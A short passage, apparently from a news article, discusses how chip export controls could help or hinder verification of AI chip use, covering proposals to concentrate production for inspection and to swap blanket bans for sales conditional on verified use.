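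Export controls can help verification or make it harder. Barnett wants governments to keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly by restricting exports of manufacturing equipment, so that inspectors have fewer factories to watch. But if the restrictions lead China to build its own complete supply chain, the records of TSMC and its suppliers will cover a smaller share of the world's chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they are trying to develop their own, though he believes they are many years behind.

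Baker and colleagues suggest that if a verifier could check how buyers used exported chips, the United States could replace some blanket bans with sales on condition of inspection. China would get better chips, American companies would earn more, and both governments would gain experience with verification. Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange. On 20 November, Trump said that he wanted China to receive only older chips and would accept selling it none.
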